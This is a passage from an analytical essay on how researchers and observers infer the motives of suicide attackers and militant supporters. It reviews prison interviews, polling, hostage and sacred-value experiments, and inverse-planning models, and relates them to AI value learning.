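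The groups are tiny, but if six people with suicidal tendencies were scattered at random among the 27 prisoners, all six would land among the would-be attackers less than 2 per cent of the time. The bigger worry is that the psychologists may have misjudged the prisoners. Stories and drawings leave a lot of room for interpretation, and a psychologist who expects to find despair in a would-be suicide attacker may well find it.

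Brym and Araj (2012) raise this objection in *Are Suicide Bombers Suicidal?*, arguing that the interviewers and the setting may have contaminated the results. The Palestinian prisoners were talking to an Israeli research team, and several of Merari's co-authors on the interview study had been officials in Israel's security service, military intelligence or administration of the occupied territories. Months in a cell after a failed mission could also make anyone depressed. The other prisoners had spent similar periods in jail, so prison alone doesn't explain the difference, but they had not planned to die and then failed.

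McCauley and Moskalenko also object that a personality disorder, by the standard American definition, has to impair a person's life or cause distress, and none of the 15 had sought help. They add that someone so passive would be unlikely to volunteer, yet about half of the attackers did. The second objection is weaker than it looks, because nine of the 15 received the diagnosis and seven had been approached by recruiters, so as few as two of the volunteers may have been avoidant-dependent.

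Araj also questions whether the sample was representative. Everyone in it was alive, and people who lose their nerve are more likely to survive. Merari answers that some of them reached the target and pressed the switch, and lived only because the bomb failed. That is convincing for those people, but Majed never set out, and timid and dependent people are probably more common in a sample that includes people like him than among the attackers who died.

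Studying only survivors probably understates how common suicidal wishes are among attackers, because someone determined to die is less likely to turn back and so less likely to end up in the sample. Merari and colleagues describe a volunteer who was supposed to attack an Israeli city but instead walked into a village grocery early in the morning and blew himself up beside the owner, who was alone. They infer that he mainly wanted to die. He may have, but he may also have panicked, or feared that someone was about to stop him. They could not interview him, so they had to infer his goal from his behaviour.

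Merari interviewed the families of 36 attackers who had died. Most of the families were both sad and proud. They said that 27 of the attackers had been active in Hamas or Islamic Jihad, 18 had been in Israeli jails and 15 had lost friends in the struggle. These attackers seem more committed than the would-be attackers in prison, which is some evidence that failed attackers do not represent successful ones well, though the two groups may differ in other ways.

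Araj's article also cites interviews with attackers' immediate families as evidence against Merari's conclusion. Parents are good witnesses to whether a son had been in jail, but much less reliable on whether he wanted to die. He may have hidden it, and a family whose neighbours honour him as a martyr would lose that comfort by calling him a suicide. Merari defended the study, and Araj and Brym (2012) replied in *Suicidality and Suicide Bombing Revisited*. Prison interviews and family interviews are prone to different errors, so agreement between them would have been persuasive, but they disagree on this question.

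### Were most of them suicidal?

In the book *The Myth of Martyrdom*, Adam Lankford goes well beyond Merari by arguing that suicide attackers in general are suicidal. In *How many suicide terrorists are suicidal?*, McCauley (2014) summarizes Lankford's case and argues against it.

Lankford argues that suicide attackers are suicidal by definition, because they arrange their own deaths. This does not establish their motive, since a soldier who deliberately dies to save his friends also arranges his own death. Lankford also compares 12 suicide attackers in the United States with 18 rampage shooters and 16 school shooters, and finds mental health problems in most of each group. McCauley objects that such shooters mostly act alone, whereas an organisation usually selects, arms and directs a suicide attacker. The organisers whom Merari interviewed mostly said that they would turn away anyone who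 wanted to die for personal reasons. They evidently missed some, as candidates had good reason to hide such a wish.

Lankford's book centres on a list of 142 attackers with risk factors for suicide and describes about 40 of them in some detail. McCauley counts roughly 3,500 suicide attackers in recent decades and suggests that, even if all 40 were suicidal, a reasonable estimate might be that 1 per cent of attackers were.

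That estimate is no better founded than Lankford's. Most of the 3,500 attackers have no known psychological history, and many died without outsiders learning their names. The lack of a record doesn't show that they were healthy. Even if forty cases were confirmed, the share of attackers who were suicidal could be anywhere from about 1 per cent to nearly 100. A longer list of people chosen because they showed signs of suicidality cannot narrow that range.

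Despite its faults, Merari's sample is a better guide, because nobody chose its members for being suicidal. Six of the 15, or 40 per cent, showed suicidal tendencies. Sampling error gives a range of about 16 to 68 per cent, before allowing for any bias. The estimate is well above McCauley's and well below Lankford's, and it applies only to Palestinians whom organisations sent on attacks during a particular period. In most of the six the tendencies were too mild for a clinical diagnosis, though at least two people spoke clearly about wanting to die.

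Lankford's other critics think he offers the wrong kind of explanation. Atran (2014), in *Martyrdom's would-be myth buster*, accuses him of overgeneralising from fragmentary material and of attributing to individual psychology what groups, ideology and strategy cause. Sela and Shackelford (2014), in *The myth of the myth of martyrdom*, add that he neglects religious belief. Gibbs defends Lankford by imagining a test of whether suicidality causes attacks, and thinks Lankford's data give good reason to expect the test to show that it does.

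Newer evidence has strengthened part of Lankford's case. *Dying to die* (Varaine, 2023) compares suicide attackers in the United States from 1948 to 2017 with other terrorists there, a comparison Lankford lacked. The suicide attackers more often had histories of child abuse, absent parents and troubled relationships, and these risk factors explained suicide terrorism better than ideology did. Varaine also finds that countries where suicide accounts for a larger share of deaths have more suicide attacks but no more terrorist attacks of other kinds. The share of Muslims in the population mattered too. We can't tell from national figures whether the attackers themselves were suicidal, and many people with unhappy childhoods never want to die, but the link between ordinary suicide and suicide attacks, and not other attacks, suggests that the two have something in common.

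Organisations probably filter out some of the most disturbed candidates. In *Interviews With, and Tests of, Palestinian Independent Assailants*, Merari and Ganor (2022) studied 45 Palestinians who had attacked Israeli targets on their own initiative. Of the 39 who took psychological tests, 26 had a psychotic background, a severe personality disorder or suicidal tendencies. Merari and Ganor identify suicidality, psychosis and national-religious ideology as the three dominant motives, and report that the type of motive affected the kind of attack. If the interviews and tests identified motives correctly in some cases, researchers could use those cases to learn how each motive affects behaviour, as Shah and colleagues' program learned a planner's faults from mazes with known rewards.

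Even if Gibbs is correct and treating suicidality would prevent many attacks, those attackers may not have wanted to die. A recruit might value honour, paradise and a payment to his family at 40 in total. He refuses if he values the rest of his life at 100, but accepts if depression lowers that value to 20, although he would still rather live than die for nothing. His depression helped to cause the attack, since treatment would have stopped him, but he died for honour, paradise and the payment.

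The 20 is also ambiguous. Perhaps depression made him underestimate a life he would have enjoyed, in which case the low value was a mistake and belongs to the planner. Or perhaps he judged his prospects correctly and cared that little about them, in which case it was part of his goal. He could not settle this by telling an interviewer how he felt, because he would say much the same in both cases. A psychologist who calls the low value a symptom is making a normative assumption that most people would also make.

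## Experiments on observers and supporters

People may agree about what counts as a symptom only because they all think about minds the same way. Some researchers have therefore studied how observers decide what an attacker wants and whether they decide well. Others have tested goals more directly by offering members of the public different peace deals and recording which ones made them more hostile.

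### Reading the purpose from the result

In 1965 the psychologists Edward Jones and Keith Davis proposed correspondent inference theory, which holds that observers often infer what a person wanted from the effects of the person's act. Abrahms repeats Jones's example of a boy who sees his mother close a door, notices that the room is quieter, and concludes that she wanted quiet, though she may have wanted to keep out a draught. An act has high correspondence if observers infer its purpose directly from its effects, and low correspondence if they think the effects were unintended or that circumstances forced the act.

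Jones and Davis also thought that observers compare the chosen act with the alternatives and learn most from effects that only the chosen act would have had. A bomb at a barracks and a bomb in a market both put pressure on a government, but only the market bomb kills shoppers. An observer who knows that the group could have attacked the barracks has some reason to think it wanted to kill shoppers. But a market is also much easier to reach, and an observer who overlooks this will infer too much from the choice.

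In his 2006 article, Abrahms used the theory to explain why attacks on civilians so rarely win concessions. The victims' compatriots assume the attackers' goal is to cause death, fear and economic damage, so they see no point in granting a limited demand. If Abrahms is right, a group with a sincere and modest political aim will fail because they don't believe its aim is modest. This weakens his 2008 argument, because such failures would not be evidence that the group wanted fellowship instead.

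### Russia, the United States and Israel

About 70 per cent of Russians opposed the first war in Chechnya, from 1994 to 1996, and by two to one they preferred an independent Chechnya to further fighting. In September 1999 three bombs in apartment buildings killed 229 people. The government blamed Chechens, although nobody has definitively established who was responsible. Afterwards only 15 per cent of Russians thought the Chechens were fighting for independence, while almost twice as many named motives such as killing Russians or bringing chaos to the country. Russians now preferred further fighting to an independent Chechnya by two to one.

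Abrahms argues that the Chechens' aim stayed the same and only the Russians' view of it changed. But the Chechens' situation had also changed. He writes himself that the agreement of August 1996 gave Chechnya de facto independence and committed Russia to giving up the territory by the end of 2001. People who wanted only independence had little reason to bomb Moscow in 1999, so it was reasonable for Russians to look for another motive. Attacks on civilians had not always hardened Russian policy. In June 1995 Chechen fighters seized more than a thousand hostages at a hospital in Budyonnovsk, and the Russian government opened talks.

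A later poll suggests that Russians distrusted the Chechens' promises at least as much as their aims. In 2002, 71 per cent still liked the idea of trading land for peace, but most no longer trusted the Chechens to keep such a bargain, usually citing the terrorist attacks.

The American case fits the theory better. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President Bush said the attackers' "true nature" was visible in the nature of their attacks. When Americans became reluctant to fly, he said the terrorists wanted to stop them flying, and when the economy shrank, he said they had wanted that too. In October he said that whoever was posting anthrax to American offices also wanted to disrupt the American way of life, though he admitted having no direct evidence of a link. The FBI later concluded that the sender was a scientist at an American government laboratory.

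Much of the public reasoned similarly. In a poll ten days after the attacks, only 15 per cent agreed that American foreign policy was part of the reason for them. The papers from Abbottabad, which offer a partial check on these inferences, suggest that bin Laden wanted American forces out of Muslim countries. That is close to what he had said in public and far from what Bush inferred.

Abrahms's third case is the first intifada, the Palestinian uprising of 1987 to 1991. About 15 per cent of the demonstrations were violent, yet 80 per cent of Israelis described the Palestinians' methods as mainly violent. When pollsters asked about the uprising's purpose, 66 per cent said it was to attack Israel's existence and 34 per cent said it was to liberate the West Bank and Gaza. The political scientist Edy Kaufman found that Israelis who saw more violence were also more likely to think that the Palestinians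 wanted to destroy Israel, whatever party they supported.

The causation behind Kaufman's correlation could run in either direction, since someone who already believes that the Palestinians want to destroy Israel may notice and remember the violent demonstrations. Israelis could also have formed this belief by listening to Palestinian leaders and militant organisations. Abrahms accepts that the leaders were inconsistent about the aims of the uprising, and that the militant organisations, as distinct from the demonstrators, opposed a two-state settlement.

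The three cases illustrate the theory but cannot test it, because Abrahms chose them to fit. He required that in a supporting case the public infers that the attackers want to destroy its society, that this belief hinders concessions, and that the attackers do not actually have this goal. The last requirement assumes that he already knew the attackers' goals. He calls the result preliminary evidence and notes that Russians and Americans both became more open to concessions over time.

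### Killing the hostages

In *The Credibility Paradox*, Abrahms (2013) tested whether killing hostages changes how people judge a group's aims, using an experiment on a national sample of adults. According to Young's *Extreme Ideas and Extreme Tactics?*, participants read a story in which a group takes some Americans hostage, demands the release of its imprisoned confederates, and promises to lay down its weapons in return. Half the stories end with the hostages unharmed and half with the group killing them. The demand is the same in both, so any difference in people's judgments must come from the killing.

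People who read that the hostages had died were 20 per cent more likely to give the group's aims the most extreme rating on a seven-point scale, and 23 per cent more likely to think it would keep its weapons after getting what it asked for. It matters whether these are relative increases or percentage points. If 30 per cent of the other readers gave the top rating, a relative increase of 20 per cent would bring that to 36 per cent, while an increase of 20 percentage points would bring it to 50 per cent.

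In *Why Terrorists Are Misunderstood* (ProSocial World, 2023), Abrahms gives a small bank transfer as an example of the demand and describes the comparison as violence versus nonviolence. But holding hostages is itself violent, so Young's version compares killing captives with sparing them.

The same article cites a study of how *The New York Times* and the London *Times* covered 158 terrorist incidents, which found that less than a tenth of the coverage dealt with the attackers' grievances. Newspaper readers may therefore judge attackers by the damage partly because they have never heard the demand, but that can't be the only reason, because every participant in the experiment read the demand.

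The experiment doesn't show that the tendency Abrahms calls a bias led anyone to a wrong answer, because the group was fictional and had no true aims to compare with the answers. Suppose that one in five groups making such a modest demand secretly wants much more, and that those groups kill their hostages 60 per cent of the time, while the sincere ones do so 30 per cent of the time. An observer who learns of a killing should then raise the probability of extreme aims from 20 per cent to 33 per cent, and would be mistaken only in raising it further.

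Talibova and Wayne's data showed that real groups' tactics are at best a weak guide to their aims. Young objects that many groups that use terrorism do have extreme demands, and that Americans questioned after 2001 may have been thinking of al-Qaeda. So Abrahms's participants were probably right to associate terrorism with more extreme aims, but nobody has measured how much they overstated the association.

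The title of Abrahms's article refers to a conflict between threats and promises. Killing a hostage makes it more believable that the group will kill again if the government refuses, but less believable that it will stop if the government agrees. A concession makes sense only if the government believes both. One reader of Young's article pointed out that a government might also refuse because giving in would encourage other groups, or because voters hate to see killers rewarded. A government could refuse for either reason even if it understood what the group wants.

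### Love for us, hatred for them

In *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014) asked 497 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians why many people on each side supported violence across the border between Israel and Gaza. Respondents rated two motives, love of their own people and hatred of the other, with higher numbers meaning a stronger motive.

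| Whose support for violence | Who gave the rating | Love of their own people | Hatred of the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israelis' | Israelis | 3.10 | 2.30 |
| Israelis' | Palestinians | 2.77 | 3.45 |
| Palestinians' | Palestinians | 3.34 | 3.29 |
| Palestinians' | Israelis | 2.23 | 3.27 |

Each side thought that love motivated its own people more than hatred did, and that the opposite was true of the enemy. Waytz and colleagues found the same pattern among 285 American Democrats and Republicans.

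The two sides misunderstand each other somewhat differently, however. Israelis rated Palestinian hatred at 3.27, almost exactly as Palestinians rated it themselves, but Palestinians rated their own love more than a point higher than Israelis did. Palestinians attributed far more hatred to Israelis than Israelis admitted to. Ratings from two languages and populations are only roughly comparable, but Israelis seem mostly to have failed to see love as a second motive, rather than to have invented the hatred.

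Waytz and colleagues say that by "bias" they mean a tendency in people's answers, not an error. People's ratings of their own side's motives are no more reliable than their ratings of the other side's, because most people would rather think they fight out of love.

In another of their studies, 331 American partisans rated the love and hatred of both parties, and the researchers offered a randomly chosen half of them money for judging the other party accurately. Partisans who weren't offered money rated the other party higher on hatred (5.27) than on love (3.89), while those who were offered it rated the other party higher on love (4.70) than on hatred (4.35). This is good evidence that people can imagine a kinder account of their opponents when they have a reason to try, but weaker evidence that the kinder account is correct. The money may have led people to guess how their opponents would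 describe themselves, since the new ratings were close to the averages that partisans gave their own parties (4.66 for love and 4.09 for hatred).

These judgements are related to what people are willing to do. Among 498 Israelis in a further sample, those who put more weight on Palestinian hatred were less willing to negotiate, although the correlation was only −0.23. *A fundamental cognitive bias increases support for violence against civilians* reports a survey of 2,462 people in Gaza and Israel during the recent war. Those who overestimated the other side's hatred and underestimated its defensive motives were more likely to support violence against civilians, after controlling for ideology, dehumanisation and perceived threat. Fear may sometimes precede these judgements. Hughes and Stewart (2025), in *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, found that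 American partisans who felt more threatened judged the other party's motives more negatively, but did not judge their own party's motives differently.

### Reasoning backwards from a plan

People do not always infer goals from results. Someone who sees a man run for a bus and miss it will still assume that he wanted to catch it. Cognitive scientists explain such judgements as inverse planning, in which the observer imagines what a fairly rational person would do in pursuit of each possible goal, then favours the goals that would make the observed actions likely. Inverse reinforcement learning uses much the same calculation.

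Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum tested this account in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009). They showed people animations of a figure moving through a simple maze, paused each one partway, and asked where the figure was heading. A program that assumed noisy rationality gave answers very similar to people's. The match was closer when the program allowed the figure's goal to change, since people readily explained detours that way. Allowing for such changes is useful in a maze, but an observer of militants who can always suppose a change of goal never has to admit that a group made a mistake.

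An observer needs to allow for imperfect planning to infer the goal behind a failed plan. Suppose a player in a puzzle walks past an easily reached blue gem, picks up the only key, and uses it on a door that leads nowhere. The key could have opened the way to a red gem instead. A perfect planner would not have done this for either gem, so an observer who assumes perfect planning cannot explain it. But suppose the observer expects people to look only a few steps ahead, and thinks such a player would do this 30 per cent of the time when seeking the red gem and 2 per cent of the time when seeking the blue one. If the observer initially considered both goals equally likely, they should now be 94 per cent sure that the player wanted the red gem, even though the player can no longer reach it.

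Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built a program on this principle in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020). The program models an agent that plans for a while, acts, and then plans again. It could recognise the agent's goals from actions that included backtracking and failure.

The method works well for a single failed attack. If police stop a bomber on the road to a barracks, an observer can still infer a good deal about the intended target. But the method is poorly suited to a campaign that fails for thirty years. A player who plans a few steps ahead and hits a locked door would try something else, so limited foresight alone can't explain why a group keeps repeating an unsuccessful tactic. The observer has to assume some other fault or some other goal, and the maze experiments don't show which.

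### When observers agree

A program that matches human judgement supports a theory of how people think. How well it finds goals depends on how well people do. The program and people may agree because both are right or because they share the same assumptions.

The psychologist Joan Miller showed how much upbringing can shape those assumptions. In *Culture and the Development of Everyday Social Explanation* (1984), she asked Americans in Chicago and Hindus in the Indian city of Mysore to explain the actions of people they knew. American adults referred more often to the person's character, while Indian adults referred more often to duties and circumstances. Young children in the two places hardly differed, and the gap widened with age, which suggests that people learn these habits.

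In one of the Indian incidents, a lawyer's motorcycle burst a tyre, and his passenger fell and hit his head. The lawyer left him at a hospital and went on to court, and the passenger later died. Americans tended to call the lawyer irresponsible or too ambitious, while Indians were more likely to mention his duty to be in court or the possibility that the injury had not looked serious. In value-learning terms, Americans explained his behaviour by what he wanted, and Indians often explained it by his obligations or what he knew. Because Americans tended to favour the same kind of explanation, agreement among a hundred of them would be little better evidence about the lawyer than the opinion of one.

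Agreement among observers is better evidence the more independent their judgements are. If 101 observers each have a 60 per cent chance of being right, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If they all rely on one assumption with a 60 per cent chance of being true, the majority will be right only 60 per cent of the time. People who watch the same news about the same enemy are much closer to the second case.

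Agreement about people's motives is better evidence when those who agree have had their past guesses corrected. Someone who misjudges why a friend is late will often hear the real reason, and after many years of such corrections, their guesses about friends deserve some trust. Israelis and Palestinians seldom correct each other this way. Even friends can't always correct a wrong guess, because they may not know the real reason themselves.

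For a machine that serves people, though, shared assumptions can be useful even if no fact makes them true. If nearly everyone would call forgetting a pill a mistake, a household assistant that treats it as one will rarely annoy its owner. Armstrong and Mindermann's hope for shared normative assumptions depends on this kind of agreement. It helps less with suicide attackers, because people disagree so much about them.

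### Changing the offer

An observer who sees a group reject a deal cannot tell whether the offer was too low or the group would have refused any offer. Raising the offer should help to distinguish these possibilities, which is why observers who can change the demonstrator's circumstances have an advantage in the theorems on intervention.

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, ran experiments with Jewish settlers in the occupied territories, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students, all of whom would have to give something up in a settlement. Each participant considered a hypothetical peace deal that required a painful compromise, such as leaving land in the West Bank or giving up the refugees' right to return to homes in Israel. Some read about the compromise alone. Others read about the same compromise with a large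 material benefit added, such as years of financial aid. In a third version, the other side also gave up something it held sacred.

Ginges and colleagues found that offers of money increased violent opposition to the deal among people who treated the issue as sacred, while a symbolic concession by the other side reduced it. Offers of money made people who did not treat the issue as sacred less opposed.

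The increase rules out a model in which land and money are two goods on one scale and everything else stays fixed. Suppose a settler values her present situation at 50 and the basic deal at 40, so she rejects it. If money worth 20 adds to the deal, its value rises to 60 and she should accept. If she cares nothing for money, the offer should make no difference. The offer can increase her opposition only if taking the money involves some further loss, or if the offer changes what she believes or how clearly she thinks.

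Several explanations survive, and each suggests another offer that might help to separate them.

| Explanation | Effect of adding money | A further test |
|---|---|---|
| The land has a price | Opposition falls | None needed |
| Selling the land is shameful in itself | Opposition rises | Give the same money with no connection to the land |
| The money shows that the other side would pay more | Opposition rises | Make a final offer that people believe is final |
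| Anger at the offer clouds people's judgement | Opposition rises | Ask the same people again after a delay |

Shame at selling belongs to the reward function, because the person does not want to be someone who sells. Expecting a better offer is a belief, and anger that impairs judgement is an error, so both belong to the planner. Shame is the explanation that fits best with the theory of sacred values. The effect of symbolic concessions also supports this explanation, because a person who was only holding out for more money should not care much about a gesture.

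However, these concessions were not purely symbolic. If Palestinians renounced the right of return, Israel would also face less risk of future claims, which even a settler with no sacred values might welcome. An apology is a better test of sacred values because it transfers nothing. Atran and Axelrod's *Reframing Sacred Values* describes the Hamas leader Mousa Abu Marzook reacting angrily to the idea of adding American aid to a deal, but calling an Israeli apology for 1948 an important beginning, though not enough. He may have meant it, or just wanted to look principled to two American professors.

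### Supporters and attackers

Atran says that later studies found the same backfire in other places and over other issues. The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012) lists research with Palestinians, Israelis, Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians. The effect appeared for causes with an obvious religious element, such as Jerusalem and Islamic law, and for others that began without one, such as Iran's right to nuclear capability. The first result was therefore probably not peculiar to one conflict. But the same circle of researchers ran these studies using similar methods, so a flaw in the methods could have affected them all.

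A refugee who refuses a hypothetical offer also gives up no actual money, and can enjoy telling an interviewer that no sum would be enough. The researchers mostly measured stated support for violence, and many people who express such support will never act on it. Atran and Axelrod rightly point out that random samples of the people affected are better than the American college students who usually take part in such experiments, but even these samples contain almost no attackers.

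The most serious objection to using the results to explain suicide attacks is that very few people who hold a sacred value become attackers. Ginges and Atran themselves say that understanding how a sacred cause spreads through a population and moves a usually small part of it to violence is a major challenge. Benmelech and colleagues list 157 Palestinian suicide attackers over more than six years. If only 100,000 Palestinians held the right of return sacred in that period, and every attacker was among them, fewer than two in a thousand of those who held the value became attackers. Something else must distinguish the attackers, perhaps a friend in the organisation, a persistent recruiter or a wish to die.

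The experiments are more useful for understanding the people who support a campaign. If supporters use militant groups as Coe and colleagues' model assumes, the settlement they would accept matters a great deal, and a government that tried to buy them off might strengthen the group it wanted to isolate. The polls that Coe and colleagues used show which settlement people prefer, and the experiments add evidence of how they would react to a payment.

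To study people more like the attackers, researchers could put the same offers to prisoners like those Merari interviewed, and to other militants for comparison. If adding money to a deal made a would-be bomber more opposed to it, and he stood by that reaction a month later, momentary anger would be a poor explanation. One observer could still say that his upbringing had taught him to feel insulted by an offer that would have improved his life, while another could answer that refusing such offers was part of the life he wanted.
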